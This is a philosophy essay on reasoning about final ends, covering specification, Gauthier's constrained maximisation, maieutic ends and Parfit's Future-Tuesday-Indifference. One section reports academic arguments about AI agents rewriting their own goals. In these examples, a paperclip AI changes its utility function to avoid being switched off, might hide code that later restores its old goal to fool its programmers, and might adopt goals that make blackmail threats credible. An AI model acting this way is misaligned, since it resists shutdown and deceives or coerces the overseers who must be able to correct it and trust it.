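In his dissertation, *Rational Deliberation of Ends* (1986), Richardson develops Aristotle's idea of practical wisdom into the proposal that a person should specify an end so that all her ends fit together as well as possible. Her trained perception of the situation helps her notice which ends are relevant. Fit has to mean more than an absence of conflict, because Clare could avoid conflict by giving up every end but one. Her ends should also support one another, and she should keep as much as she can of what mattered to her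 in each.

### Research or teaching

Clare is considering whether to specify a worthwhile working life as one spent making discoveries in chemistry or one spent teaching chemistry to children who would otherwise give it up. Research would require a doctorate and then probably several short contracts in different cities. Teaching would require a year's training, and there are schools in her home town.

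Clare also wants to stay near her father, keep playing in a string quartet and go on learning. If she treats these ends as fixed, she can check both careers against them. Teaching fits better with staying near her father and playing in the quartet, and research fits better with learning. An instrumentalist would not object to this, because she would be choosing between the careers on the basis of ends she already has.

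Clare would still need to know how much each end matters. The Victorian philosopher Henry Sidgwick thought that rational choice requires a common measure of value. Garver, in a review of Richardson's book, explains why Richardson disagrees. Sidgwick wanted to derive particular choices from a few general principles, but people are often surer of concrete judgments than of general ones. Clare may be certain that it was worth spending an afternoon helping a frightened pupil balance an equation, but have no idea whether happiness is the only thing worth having.

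On Richardson's account, Clare does not have to treat any of her ends as fixed. She asks what being near her father involves, and realises that she had assumed it meant living in the same town. In fact, she wants to see him most weeks and be able to reach him quickly if he gets worse. There is a university two hours away, so research is possible after all. She then asks what drew her to research. She remembers that, during a summer in a laboratory, she loved working on a question nobody had answered, but did not much mind who answered it. She could do that in a school if her pupils tested the water in the local river and tried to explain what they found. This also changes what she wants from teaching, which she had thought of as getting children through an exam. She decides to teach in this way, an end she did not have when she started deliberating.

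Clare might also have found that two of her ends were incompatible. Elijah Millgram's dissertation, *Instrumental and Non-Instrumental Practical Reasoning*, argues that learning what one's desires are really for can show that they conflict, and that this can rationally require changing them. If Clare had learned that most senior chemists spend their days applying for grants, she might have seen that she could not both rise in the profession and keep working at a bench.

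Some of these changes do more than specify an end. Garver describes someone who wants to be a doctor but finds law school more attractive as he learns more about medicine. Being a lawyer is not a way of being a doctor, so he has dropped his end rather than specified it. He may, however, have been specifying a wider end all along, such as having a worthwhile career.

Richardson says that a specification satisfies the original norm and also changes its content. Furlan objects that it cannot do both. This seems too strong, since someone who wanted a car and now wants a red car has a new desire, and a red car would still satisfy the old one. But the objection does apply to Clare's interest in research. If she wanted to make discoveries herself and is now content to help pupils make theirs, she has replaced part of her end. Richardson's account therefore requires that fit justify replacing ends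 as well as narrowing them.

Fit can also change too easily. *Practical Reasoning Through Coherent Goal Specification* (2001) warns that small changes in circumstances can radically change which set of goals is most coherent. If the quartet broke up, or a laboratory opened in the next street, Clare might have to redesign her working life. To avoid this, she would have to give some weight to keeping the ends she has already settled on.

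### Tenenbaum on indeterminate ends

Clare's end is very vague, but Sergio Tenenbaum thinks this is normal. He calls an end indeterminate if the agent has not specified all its relevant aspects in advance. His example in *Rational Powers in Action I* is someone writing a book who has not decided exactly how good or how long it has to be, or when she must finish it. Tenenbaum thinks indeterminate ends are "the only ends we have". Even someone running for the 8.15 train, who seems to have a definite end, has probably not decided how hard she would push past other passengers to catch it.

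If Tenenbaum is right, people do not finish specifying their ends before they start to reason about means. Clare will keep deciding what good teaching is as long as she teaches. This is awkward for decision theory, which needs a utility for each outcome. The farmer in the earlier example could say what a covered field was worth to him, but Clare is still working out what a life of teaching is worth to her.

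Indeterminate ends do not, however, refute instrumentalism. Tenenbaum presents his own theory as one of instrumental rationality, and it does not assess basic ends. He imagines wanting to put up a monument in his backyard to the philosopher Jakob Fries. The wish may be stupid, but the theory assesses only whether he pursues it coherently and efficiently.

Brunero, in *The Extended Theory of Instrumental Rationality and Means-Ends Coherence*, also sets out the theory's rule for conflicts. When an agent realises that she cannot achieve all her ends together, she gives up at least one of those that conflict. The rule does not specify which one. If Clare cannot both take a doctorate abroad and see her father every week, she can comply by giving up either.

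### Whether desire or value decides

Clare needs a basis for choosing one specification over another, or her choice is arbitrary. If that basis is a desire she already has, she has only worked out how to satisfy her desires, which instrumentalists agree people can do by reasoning. Bernard Williams, who held that a person's reasons depend on her existing motivations, counted deciding what would make for an entertaining evening as one way of deliberating from those motivations.

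If instead the value of the work favours teaching, whatever Clare wants, then she is reasoning about what is worth doing, as Parfit thinks people can, and the specification just records her conclusion. Wiggins attributes a similar view to Aristotle, who holds that people wish for the good because they think it good, rather than thinking it good because they wish for it. Either way, specification does not seem to be a further kind of reasoning that could settle ends.

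Richardson cannot simply answer that value decides, because he accepts a form of internalism, the view that a person's reasons must be connected to what could motivate her. He says this view keeps him from dismissing the Humean challenge.

He answers that an agent can revise each of her ends in light of the others. Clare revised her idea of being near her father when she thought about research, and her idea of teaching when she thought about what she had liked in research. The instrumentalist assumes that some desire stays fixed while the agent uses it to test the others, but Clare used no single end as the test throughout.

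An instrumentalist could reply that Clare had deeper desires all along, for discovery and for being useful, and that the river project satisfies them best. But until she thought about it, her desire for discovery did not settle whether helping pupils discover things would count, so her earlier desires were not definite enough to determine her choice of that project.

They may also have been compatible with other outcomes. Clare could have joined the university two hours away, given up the quartet and satisfied her wish to be useful by teaching undergraduates. It is not obvious which of the two lives fits better, and Furlan complains that advocates of specification have not fully explained how to compare rivals. Richardson does not think the choice has to be settled by a principle. In a passage Garver quotes, the person deliberating is sovereign and "declares closure". This is reasonable if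 both careers are good and fit about equally well, because Clare can then rationally choose either. Fit has still ruled out many other careers, such as a research career that would keep her abroad for years.

Philosophers who doubt that people can reason about final ends often accept some specification. They may agree that Clare can revise her idea of a career, but think that she cannot reason about an ultimate end, which she values solely for its own sake, because she has nothing further to test it against. Richardson argues that people can specify and even adopt ultimate ends through deliberation. A person can test a general end against her more particular judgments. If Clare believed that pleasure was all she ultimately wanted, her conviction that visiting her father on his worst days is worthwhile would count against that belief.

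A Humean could accept most of this. Instrumentalists rule out only the criticism that an end is irrational in itself, and Richardson does not make that criticism if he faults an end only for fitting poorly with other ends. But he does refute the view that deliberation always starts from fixed and definite final ends.

Whether he refutes more than this depends on how we understand the concrete judgments he relies on. Clare's certainty about the frightened pupil may just express what she cares about, in which case a Humean can treat it as one more desire. But if it is a judgment that could be true or false regardless of what she cares about, she is reasoning about value.

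### Ends that are all bad

Richardson's account is most persuasive about people like Clare, whose ends are all decent. Suppose Victor wants a glorious working life, and also wants to be rich, to be feared, and to humiliate the people who once snubbed him. He considers becoming a debt collector, but decides that lending money at ruinous rates would fit his other ends better, because he would get rich and some of the people who snubbed him would have to beg him for more time. He also realises that only his debtors need to fear him. Victor has revised some of his ends so that they fit together well, and he is more dangerous than he was when they were vague.

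Few people are as consistent as Victor. If he loved his daughter and she was ashamed of him, his ends would conflict, and he might give up moneylending to keep her respect. But he could also make his ends fit together again by raising her to admire what he does. Either solution would leave him with ends that support one another, so fit alone can't determine which is better.

Richardson could say that Victor lacks the trained perception that practical wisdom requires. Victor sees a debtor's fear as a sign of success, but a person with a better upbringing would see it as a reason to stop. This explains what has gone wrong with Victor, but we cannot judge whether an upbringing is good by how well it fits his ends.

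Richardson's dissertation also develops a Kantian version of the theory, which includes ends that people are obliged to have. Kant thought that the happiness of others was one of them. Victor's career conflicts with that end, but he has not adopted it. Richardson would therefore need to show that Victor is obliged to adopt it, and how well it fits with the ends Victor already has could not show this.

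Agnes Callard has defended, on Aristotle's behalf, the stronger claim that a person without a good end cannot deliberate well even about means. *The Efficacy of the Good* (O'Connell 2018) pursues a similar idea. On this view, Victor may be efficient, but he does not deliberate well when he chooses moneylending. Even if this is right about him, it does not describe any reasoning that would take him from his present ends to better ones.

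Experience might change Victor's ends where fit does not. Millgram's dissertation argues that people can learn what is worth wanting by attending to what gives them pleasure, and that love and friendship have a role in rationally adjusting ends. Victor might find that frightening people bores him, or make a friend whose good opinion he comes to value. Either would give him a reason, independent of his current ends, to change them. But he might instead enjoy the work and make friends who enjoy it too. Garver notes that Richardson himself expects "interest, perversity, vice and stupidity" to remain the most stubborn obstacles to reasoning about ends, even after philosophers have answered the theoretical objections.

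## A bargain that will not be repeated: adopting an end because having it pays

Victor's ends may give him a reason to become someone who thinks honesty is worth something in itself, even though they give him no reason to think so now. If other dealers could often tell who would cheat them, and refused to deal fairly with those people, Victor might get richer by coming to care about keeping his word. He would then have acquired a better end through means-ends reasoning, without first judging that it was better. The philosopher David Gauthier built a theory of morality on this possibility in *Morals by Agreement* (1986).

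Suppose Victor has a gold watch and a dealer called Ines has a ring, and each would rather have what the other has. They agree to swap by leaving sealed boxes in two lockers. They will never meet again, nobody else will hear how the deal went, and either of them could leave an empty box. Their utilities are:

| | Ines leaves the ring | Ines leaves an empty box |
|---|---|---|
| Victor leaves the watch | 2/3 each | Victor 0, Ines 1 |
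| Victor leaves an empty box | Victor 1, Ines 0 | 1/3 each |

If Ines leaves the ring, Victor gets 1 by cheating and 2/3 by keeping the agreement. If she leaves an empty box, he gets 1/3 by cheating and 0 by keeping it. Either way he does better by cheating, and so does she, so they both cheat and get 1/3 each instead of 2/3. Game theorists call this a one-shot Prisoner's Dilemma. Promising beforehand would not help, because each would have the same reason to break the promise.

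### When caring about agreements pays

In Gauthier's terms, a straightforward maximiser always chooses the act with the highest expected utility. A constrained maximiser keeps a fair and mutually beneficial agreement if she expects the other person to keep it too. Otherwise she acts as a straightforward maximiser would, so she will cheat someone she expects to cheat her.

If everyone's character were completely visible, two constrained maximisers would each get 2/3 from a swap, and a straightforward maximiser would never get more than 1/3, because nobody would leave him anything. If character were completely hidden, a constrained maximiser could not tell whom to trust. Gauthier assumes that people are in between, or "translucent", so others can judge them better than by guessing but are sometimes wrong.

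To find out when a constrained maximiser does better than a straightforward one, let u″ be the utility of mutual cooperation and u′ the utility of mutual cheating, with 1 for exploiting someone and 0 for being exploited. Let r be the share of constrained maximisers in the population, and p the chance that two of them recognise each other and cooperate when they meet. Let q be the chance that a constrained maximiser who meets a straightforward one mistakenly trusts him, while he recognises her and exploits her. In all other meetings both people cheat and get u′.

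A constrained maximiser can therefore expect u′, with two adjustments. With probability rp she meets another constrained maximiser and they cooperate, which gains her u″ − u′. With probability (1 − r)q she meets a straightforward maximiser who exploits her, which costs her u′. Her expected utility is

u′ + rp(u″ − u′) − (1 − r)qu′.

A straightforward maximiser gains 1 − u′ whenever he exploits someone, which happens with probability rq. His expected utility is

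u′ + rq(1 − u′).

Hers is higher if rp(u″ − u′) is greater than rq(1 − u′) + (1 − r)qu′. Dividing both sides by rq(u″ − u′) gives Gauthier's condition:

p/q > (1 − u′)/(u″ − u′) + (1 − r)u′/[r(u″ − u′)].

With Victor's utilities, where u′ is 1/3 and u″ is 2/3, this becomes p/q > 1 + 1/r. If half the population are constrained maximisers, they must be more than three times as likely to recognise one another as to be exploited when they meet a cheat. If 90% are, the ratio p/q must exceed about 2.11. The required ratio never falls below 2, because a cheat has more opportunities in a population of trusting people.

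Suppose r is 0.5, p is 0.8 and q is 0.2. A constrained maximiser then expects a payoff of about 0.43 and a straightforward maximiser expects 0.40, so Victor would gain by becoming a constrained maximiser. But if cheats succeeded twice as often, with q at 0.4, the constrained maximiser would expect 0.40 and the straightforward one about 0.47, so Victor should stay as he is.

The result also depends on how many other people are already constrained maximisers. When p/q is 4, becoming one is advantageous only if they make up more than a third of the population. The formula treats that share as fixed, which is reasonable for a newcomer to a large town but not for two people who are both deciding whether to become constrained maximisers. Franssen (1994), in *Constrained maximization reconsidered*, argues that Gauthier's reasoning applies only to a single rational actor who joins a population of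 simple rule-followers. When two rational actors face each other, both will choose constrained maximisation only under very demanding assumptions.

With p at 0.8 and q at 0.2, Victor and Ines can each expect 0.6 if both reform and 0.33 if neither does. If only one reforms, that one can expect 0.27 and the other 0.47. Victor should therefore reform only if he thinks there is more than a one in three chance that Ines will, and the same holds for her. If each expects the other to remain a cheat, neither will reform.

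### Whether it is rational to keep the agreement

Suppose Victor reforms, Ines notices, and she leaves the ring. Victor is now at his locker with the watch. He had to be trustworthy to get Ines to leave the ring, but she has already left it. He would still do better by his original preferences if he left an empty box. Gauthier thinks it is rational to leave the watch, because an act is rational if it comes from a disposition it was rational to acquire.

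Parfit rejects this inference in *Reasons and Persons* (1984). He imagines a robber who threatens to kill a man's children unless the man opens a safe. The man takes a drug that makes him irrational for a while, so that threats have no effect on him and the robber gains nothing by carrying them out. Taking the drug is rational, but what the man does under its influence, such as inviting the robber to carry out his threat, is still irrational. Similarly, being honest could be useful to Victor even if leaving the watch is irrational.

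MacIntosh argues in *Two Gauthiers?* (1989) that Gauthier's principle does not even consistently favour honesty. Suppose Victor knows that the ring is in the locker before he has to leave anything. A disposition to cheat would then benefit him most. If he can acquire that disposition, it is rational to do so, and by Gauthier's principle it is then rational to act on it and leave an empty box.

Gauthier could reply that the disposition has to be permanent, since Ines would not trust Victor if he could drop it at the locker. This explains why Victor would have wanted a permanent disposition before the deal, but it gives him no reason to be glad of it afterwards. If the disposition works like a hypnotic command that makes him leave the watch whatever he prefers, he is not keeping the agreement voluntarily. MacIntosh concludes that such a person has rationally caused himself to behave irrationally.

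MacIntosh prefers a different account, in which Victor acquires a preference for cooperating, for its own sake, with people who share that preference. Suppose that doing so is worth 1/2 to him in addition to what he gets from the swap. Leaving the watch is then worth 2/3 + 1/2, or about 1.17, while cheating is still worth 1. Any added value above 1/3 would be enough. Victor leaves the watch because he now most wants to, and he has no reason to go back to being a cheat. The preference doesn't make him easy to exploit either, because it applies only to people who share it.

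This account answers Parfit's objection by giving up Gauthier's principle. It is rational for Victor to leave the watch because of what he now wants, not because it was to his advantage to start wanting it. But the account also gives up Gauthier's view of morality as a constraint on the pursuit of one's own interests, since Victor is unconstrained and pursues his new interests as efficiently as he did his old ones. MacIntosh also allows that some people may be unable to acquire such a preference, and they can have only the hypnotic kind of honesty.

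### Choosing an end for one reason and pursuing it for another

It may seem impossible to adopt a final end because it pays. If Victor takes up honesty for the money, honesty looks like a means to money, and he should abandon it whenever cheating would pay more.

Schmidtz (2008) answers in *Choosing Ends* that people can choose an end for one reason and pursue it for another. In his example, a teenager named Kate wants to settle on a career but has no idea what to do with her life. She decides to become a surgeon and comes to care about surgery for its own sake. Schmidtz calls her original end of settling on a career a maieutic end, after the Greek for midwifery, because she achieves it by coming to have other ends.

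If Kate had gone into surgery only for prestige, she would lose her reason to continue once she stopped caring about prestige. By contrast, once she has settled on a career, settling on one is no longer a goal for her to pursue, but she still has her reasons to operate. Schmidtz allows that she may go on valuing having a career. He compares this to a parked car, which is always valuable to its owner but becomes something to pursue only if the brake fails and it rolls down the hill.

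Choosing a final end is rarely a single act of will. Schmidtz thinks people often grow into their ends by habit, as when someone who wants a person to love gradually becomes devoted to a particular one. Victor could not start to care about honesty on the morning of the swap. He would have to keep his agreements for some time, at first for the money, and he might never come to care about anything but the money. The numbers in Gauthier's condition do not include this risk, or whatever Victor would lose by dealing honestly while he was still learning to like it.

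Schmidtz thinks that maieutic ends let means-ends reasoning apply to final ends in a way that specification does not. Someone who decides to run two miles for exercise has chosen a form of exercise without considering whether to want exercise. Kate, however, considered what to want when she asked which career would satisfy her wish for one.

This seems only to move the problem back a step, since Kate's wish for a career also needs a justification. Schmidtz treats that wish as part of a more general end of finding something to live for. He offers three models of this general end. In the simplest, people just have it. In the second, they have it because finding something to live for strengthens their will to survive, and survival is an end they are born with. In the third, survival is also justified, because people must stay alive to pursue the ends they have found. The ends then support each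 other in a circle. Schmidtz compares the survival instinct to a launching pad, which a rocket needs at the start and then leaves behind.

The circle explains why Kate had a reason to find some final end, but not which end would be a good one. Schmidtz suggests that an end gives someone more to live for if it makes her feel that she is doing something important, draws on her talents, and is hard without being overwhelming. A man who aims only at being high on drugs does badly by these standards, because he becomes less able to pursue anything and other people cannot depend on him. But Victor's moneylending does well, because it is difficult, he is good at it, and he feels important when his debtors beg him for time.

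Schmidtz aims to show only that final ends can be rational as choices, not that they can be rational in themselves. Instrumentalists can accept that final ends are rational in this limited sense. Fehige (2001), in *Instrumentalism*, builds an exception into the doctrine for cases where having an end affects how far people attain their ends. Victor's reason to become honest falls under this exception.

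### Agents that can rewrite their own goals

A person has to change slowly, but an artificial agent might be able to edit its goals directly. In *The Superintelligent Will* (2012), the philosopher Nick Bostrom argues that it would usually have a reason not to. His example of a simple final goal (his term for a final end) is to make as many paperclips as possible. An agent with this goal will probably make more paperclips in future if it still wants to make them, so it has an instrumental reason to protect the goal from change.

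Bostrom lists four kinds of exception:

- Others may be able to see the agent's goals and decide how to treat it accordingly. An agent that nobody trusts to keep its side of a bargain could adopt keeping its commitments as a final goal and let others check that it has done so.
- Others may have preferences about what the agent's goals are, and the agent may want to satisfy or frustrate those preferences.
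- The agent may have a final goal about its own goals, such as becoming the kind of agent that compassion motivates.
- Part of the agent's utility function may cost more to store or process than it is worth, if it concerns a situation that will almost certainly never arise.

Bostrom also describes people who do not particularly like children but decide to have one because they predict they will come to value the child for its own sake. They may want to become someone who cares about another person in that way, or they may want the experience of being a parent and accept the change in their values as part of it.

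The exception about trust is Gauthier's argument applied to machines. *AGI Safety Literature Review* (Everitt, Lea and Hutter, 2018) also mentions an agent that changes its goals so that it will always honour contracts. *An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function in Violation of the Orthogonality Thesis* (Miller, Yampolskiy and Häggström, 2020) gives a more detailed example, in which an AI that cares only about paperclips realises that its programmers will probably switch it off. It could promise to look after their interests, but the programmers know it would have no reason to keep the promise once it no longer feared them. So it changes its utility function to give equal weight to paperclips and to what the programmers want, because it expects to make more paperclips this way than if they switched it off.

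In this story the AI uses its old utility function to decide whether to adopt the new one. Miller and colleagues add that it would have no reason to make the change unless it cared how others would treat it and they could see at least part of its utility function. It would do even better if it could fool them, perhaps by hiding a program that would later restore its old goal. The programmers therefore need evidence that is hard to fake. The AI's reputation is also less useful as a guarantee if it can change its goals, because after breaking a promise it can regain trust by rewriting itself again.

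An agent may adopt a new end because doing so serves its old one, but its later choices will then follow the new end. Miller and colleagues imagine that the paperclip maximiser makes an alliance with an AI that wants only thumbtacks. To trust each other, both change their utility functions to weight paperclips and thumbtacks equally. A more powerful AI that loves thumbtacks and hates paperclips then threatens them with war unless they adopt its goals. They agree because they expect peace to bring enough extra thumbtacks to make up for the loss of every paperclip. Each change was rational by the goals the AI had at the time, but the former paperclip maximiser now wants to rid the universe of paperclips.

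The paperclip AI could have protected itself by making its second utility function forbid any change that was bad for paperclips. But this would have made it a less reliable ally, since the other AI wanted to know that its partner's concern for thumbtacks would last.

The same thing could happen to Victor. Suppose he learns to care about keeping his word so that he can get rich, and then comes to care so much about honest work that he gives up moneylending and dies poor. He would not regret it, but his earlier self would have thought the decision to reform a disaster. Those who hope to derive morality from self-interest may welcome this. But it also means that a calculating person who foresaw it would have a reason either not to reform or to acquire a weaker preference that covered only profitable deals.

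### How much of morality the calculation supports

Calculation can give someone with no moral concerns a reason to acquire one. This is a substantial result for Gauthier, and it does not require any end to be rational in itself. But the reason depends on whether the other person can detect cheating and has something to withhold. Ines can withhold her ring, but Victor's debtors have nothing he needs except their repayments. He can become completely reliable in his dealings with Ines and still go on ruining his debtors. Gauthier accepts that those who cannot take part in mutual benefit, such as animals, fall outside a morality of this kind.

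Threats can pay, just as promises can. Punishing a debtor who has fled abroad costs Victor more than he could recover, so a debtor who knows this may not take his threats seriously. If Victor came to enjoy revenge for its own sake, and his debtors could see it, more of them would pay. His old ends give him the same reason to make this change as to be honest with Ines. Miller and colleagues make a similar point about blackmail. An AI could profit by visibly acquiring a goal that makes it carry out its threats, and its potential victims could profit by acquiring a strong aversion to giving in.

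The calculation does not always favour fair terms either. Gauthier's constrained maximiser cooperates only when the outcome is at least nearly fair, but Miller and colleagues describe two agents who must agree how to split $100 or else get nothing. If one is known to find anything less than $80 unbearable, the other will probably accept $20. Being unreasonable therefore gets an agent more money, unless the other agent is unreasonable too, in which case neither gets anything.

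Complete honesty can also be a disadvantage. In another of their examples, an AI defends a castle that is equally likely to be strong or weak. Attackers will leave if they know the castle is strong, destroy it if they know it is weak, and raid only the surrounding fields if they are unsure. An AI that cannot lie will announce that the castle is strong whenever it is, so if it says nothing, attackers will infer that the castle is weak. This AI loses the castle half the time. If everyone knows that the AI can lie, its announcements are worthless, so attackers stay unsure and the AI loses some crops every time, which may well be better.

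Miller and colleagues imagine many AIs in very strong competition. The AIs can barely get enough resources to survive, and they get more if they put more weight on being good allies. Each gives up a little more of its original goal to stay ahead of the others, until almost none of it is left. They would all do better if they agreed to limit how much they give up, but each would gain by secretly exceeding the limit.

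An agent with no rivals is at the opposite extreme. Miller and colleagues think that an AI that quickly became the most powerful agent in its environment would have no reason of this kind to change its goals. Plato tells a similar story, in which Gyges has a ring that makes him invisible, so he can do wrong without being caught. MacIntosh reads Gauthier as recognising that a purely self-interested person who could deceive everyone and escape punishment would have no reason to be fair.

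But it matters when such a person finds the ring. If Victor already cares about keeping agreements for their own sake, becoming invisible makes it easier for him to cheat but doesn't make him want to. Similarly, by the time the AI in the story by Miller and colleagues is strong enough to turn everyone into paperclips, it no longer wants to, because it really did change its goals while it was weak. If Victor had found the ring before he needed anyone's trust, he would have had no reason to acquire the preference for keeping agreements and, by Gauthier's argument, he would have nothing to regret.

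## Indifference to future Tuesdays: whether a consistent preference can be irrational

Victor had a reason to become honest only because dishonesty would lose him bargains he wanted. Instrumentalists can accept this kind of criticism because it appeals to what he already wants. Parfit thinks some ends can be criticized whatever else the person wants. His best-known example is a man whose strange preference harms only himself, so it tests instrumentalism without involving morality.

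### Parfit's hedonist

In *Reasons and Persons*, Parfit imagines a hedonist who cares greatly about the quality of his future experiences, and cares equally about every part of his future except Tuesdays. Parfit calls this "Future-Tuesday-Indifference". The man minds pain as much as anyone does when a Tuesday arrives, but he never cares about pain or pleasure on future Tuesdays. He would choose a painful operation next Tuesday over a much less painful one next Wednesday.

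The hedonist has his facts right. He knows that the Tuesday operation will hurt more, that he is the one who will suffer it, and that Tuesday is only a name on a calendar. His choice of means is also sound, because he wants to avoid pain on days other than Tuesday and booking the operation for Tuesday achieves that. Hume's account therefore gives no grounds for calling his preference irrational.

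Parfit disagrees, because he thinks the hedonist has no reason for his preference. In his view, a reason to do something is usually a feature that makes it worth wanting, as when someone reads a book because it is witty. The hedonist prefers agony to mild pain only because the agony will fall on a Tuesday, which does not make it any more worth having. Parfit concludes that preferring the worse of two pains for no reason is irrational, so some desires are irrational in themselves.

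This conclusion is modest, because Parfit uses "irrational" for anything open to rational criticism and thinks that few actual desires are irrational in this way. It is not irrational to love cold showers, or to hate the sound of squeaking chalk but not mind very similar squeaks. He mentions Thomas Nagel's example of someone who wants there to be parsley on the moon, and calls this desire an excellent whim. Even choosing the worse of two pains can be rational, for instance if a person regards it as a penance or wants to become tougher.

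Parfit answers the objection that the hedonist is too bizarre to judge by comparing him with people whose attitudes are closer to ordinary ones. Many people care more about the near future than the distant future, which Parfit thinks is perhaps defensible. He imagines a man who cares equally about everything in the next twelve months and half as much about anything later. This man would choose three weeks of pain thirteen months from now over two weeks of pain eleven months from now. Another man cares greatly about strangers who live within a mile of his home and very little about anyone further away. After a flood, he gives generously to people within the mile and nothing to people a quarter of a mile beyond it. Parfit finds it hard to see how either cutoff could make such a difference.

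### Whether the day of the week is arbitrary

Podgorski (2025), in *Rationality and Time Bias*, simplifies the example with Garfield, who would rather have pain on any other day than on a Monday, although it feels the same every day. He would choose an operation without anaesthetic next Tuesday over one with anaesthetic next Monday. Unlike Parfit's hedonist, he has the same attitude to past pain, and is relieved to learn that a forgotten childhood accident happened on a Tuesday. If there is something wrong with his preference, it must be that he cares which day the pain falls on.

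Parfit complains that such people care about when a pain occurs and not about anything in the pain itself. But parents care more about a pain when it is their own child's, and that is not a feature of the pain itself either. Podgorski therefore thinks the better complaint is that Garfield's preference is arbitrary, meaning that it depends on a difference that gives him no reason to prefer one thing to another. A preference for chocolate ice cream over vanilla is not arbitrary in this sense, because liking the taste of chocolate more is a reason to choose it.

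Humeans can reply that nobody has reasons for basic preferences, so Garfield is not at fault for lacking one. A less radical reply is that some preferences are neutral, meaning that people may have them without a reason, just as they may do things that morality neither requires nor forbids. But this reply is less convincing for Parfit's hedonist. In an interview, Parfit (1995) said that the fact that the agony is much worse is a reason not to prefer it. If so, the hedonist has a reason against his preference, and it is not neutral.

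Garfield might also get a reason from the preference itself. Suppose that a person's good consists in getting what he wants, and that he has reason to care about his own good. Garfield wants his pain to come on a Tuesday, so it is in one way better for him if it does, and he therefore has a reason for his preference. This looks like the bootstrapping that let Jo give herself a reason to use a cleaver. Podgorski agrees that the result is odd, since Garfield cannot have formed the preference because of a reason that did not exist until he had it. But Podgorski points out that the result follows from these two assumptions, which many philosophers accept.

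An instrumentalist who shares the feeling that something is wrong with Garfield might try to define "arbitrary" without mentioning reasons. Days of the week are human conventions, so perhaps a preference is arbitrary if it treats things differently when they do not differ in nature. In *Natural Arbitrariness* (2010), the philosopher Richard Chappell gives a counterexample to this definition. He imagines someone who cares fully about future pain under a full moon, half as much under a half-moon, and not at all under a new moon. The phases of the moon are natural, and this person's concern varies with them in a regular way, but he seems as crazy as the hedonist.

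The charge of arbitrariness therefore depends on the claim that some facts are reasons to prefer one thing to another and others are not, whatever people want. Podgorski thinks readers can then conclude either that the case against Garfield is weaker than it looked or, as Parfit did, that Garfield is so obviously irrational that any theory that cannot explain why must be false.

### Street's coherent eccentric

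Sharon Street's *In Defense of Future Tuesday Indifference* (2009) defends the hedonist. She thinks a person's reasons depend on the values he starts from, so someone who coherently did not care about future Tuesdays would have no reason to care about them. In her view, he seems irrational because we do not imagine him in enough detail.

Chappell sets out her argument in *Against a Defense of Future Tuesday Indifference* (2009). In Parfit's version, the man starts to care about Tuesday's pain when Monday ends at midnight. On Monday he plots to put himself in agony the next day, and on Tuesday he tries to undo the plot. It is almost as if a different person took over his body once a week. This complicates our reaction, because we may be objecting to how the man on Monday treats the man on Tuesday.

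Street therefore imagines Indy, who does not mind Tuesday pain even when Tuesday comes. Perhaps because of some odd evolutionary history, he becomes detached from pain every Tuesday, like a Buddhist monk distancing himself from the pain of hot coals. He lies calmly on the operating table and has no regrets on Wednesday. Given these reactions, his choice to book the operation for Tuesday seems quite sensible.

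Chappell objects that Indy's preference seems sensible only because he does not really suffer on Tuesdays. If someone locked Indy in a dungeon without a calendar, he could work out that it was Tuesday by noticing that he no longer minded pain. Indy cares about how the pain will feel, and an ordinary hedonist with his constitution would make the same choice. As a test, Chappell offers Indy a choice between moderate suffering on Wednesday and intense suffering on Tuesday, produced by a machine that also makes him believe it is Wednesday so that he cannot detach himself. If he chooses Wednesday, he was never indifferent to suffering on Tuesdays, and if he chooses Tuesday, he no longer seems reasonable.

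Chappell is right that Indy is not the man we were asked about. Chappell's test also weakens Street's explanation of why the hedonist seems irrational, because he still seems irrational when we know exactly what he will feel. But the test doesn't prove that he is irrational. Street could accept that a coherent agent might choose the machine on Tuesday, and say that his mind would be so unlike ours that our reaction to him is weak evidence about his reasons.

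### Gin, petrol and sound deliberation

In *Internal and External Reasons* (1979), Bernard Williams argued more generally that a person has a reason to do something only if sound deliberation from their existing motives could motivate them to do it.

Williams imagines a man who wants a gin and tonic and believes that the bottle in front of him contains gin, but it contains petrol. If the man mixes the petrol with tonic and drinks it, his belief and his desire explain why. But Williams thinks it would be very odd to say that he has a reason to drink it. He only thinks he has one, like Parfit in the example where he jumps into the canal to escape an imaginary fire. If the man deliberated without the false belief, he would not want to drink what is in the bottle.

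For Williams, sound deliberation includes much more than correcting beliefs and finding means. A person can work out how to fit several plans into a day by changing their order, or decide which of two conflicting aims matters more to him. He can make a vague aim definite, as Clare did. Imagining more clearly what something would be like may also create or remove a desire for it. The motives he starts from include his loyalties, emotional habits and ways of judging things, as well as his appetites. But deliberation must be able to lead from these to the new motive. Williams considers a man who needs medicine but has no interest in preserving his health. If the man's indifference does not depend on a false belief, and no deliberation would change it, Williams accepts that he has no reason to take the medicine.

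The hedonist may have such a route. He knows what agony is like, and he might begin to dread it if he pictured himself on the operating table next Tuesday. Williams could then say that the hedonist had a reason to choose Wednesday all along. But the hedonist might picture it perfectly and still not care. On Williams's view, he would then have no reason on Monday to avoid the agony, although he would have a strong one on Tuesday, when he wanted it to stop. Williams could not add that people always have reason to provide for what they will want later, because the hedonist has no motive on Monday that could lead him to that conclusion.

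Korsgaard pointed out in 1986 that Williams's condition does not by itself favour Hume, because it leaves open which principles of deliberation are sound. If giving equal weight to equal pains is a principle of reason, the hedonist can reach a motive to choose Wednesday by following it. A Humean has to show separately that there is no such principle.

Humeans also cannot avoid the problem by saying that nobody who thought clearly would be indifferent to future Tuesdays. Parfit replies that if this is true by definition, the Humean has built a judgment about which desires are irrational into the word "clearly". If it is a prediction about what people would want after thinking clearly, it may be false. Even if it is true, Parfit thinks a complete theory should be able to explain what would be wrong with such a desire.

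John McDowell objected in 1995 that deliberation might not be the only way to come to see a reason. Someone with a bad upbringing might need something more like a conversion to see correctly what he had missed. If the hedonist came to care about Tuesdays in this way, McDowell could say that the hedonist had discovered a reason, while Williams would say that he had acquired a new motive, and the change alone would not show which of them was right.

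### Utility functions and the money pump

Most instrumentalists do not think that anything goes. They require preferences to be consistent, and this might be enough to rule out the hedonist. In the 1940s, the mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern worked out what it takes for preferences among gambles to be consistent. They proposed roughly four conditions:

- The person can compare any two gambles, if only by being indifferent between them.
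- If she prefers A to B and B to C, she prefers A to C. This condition is called transitivity.
- If she ranks B between A and C, there is some gamble between A and C that she finds exactly as good as B.
- If she prefers A to B, she also prefers a gamble that might give her A to an otherwise identical gamble that might give her B.

They proved that if someone's preferences meet these conditions, there is a utility function such that she always prefers the gamble with the higher expected utility. This result justifies representing the farmer's preferences about his field with numbers, but it does not restrict which outcomes get high numbers.

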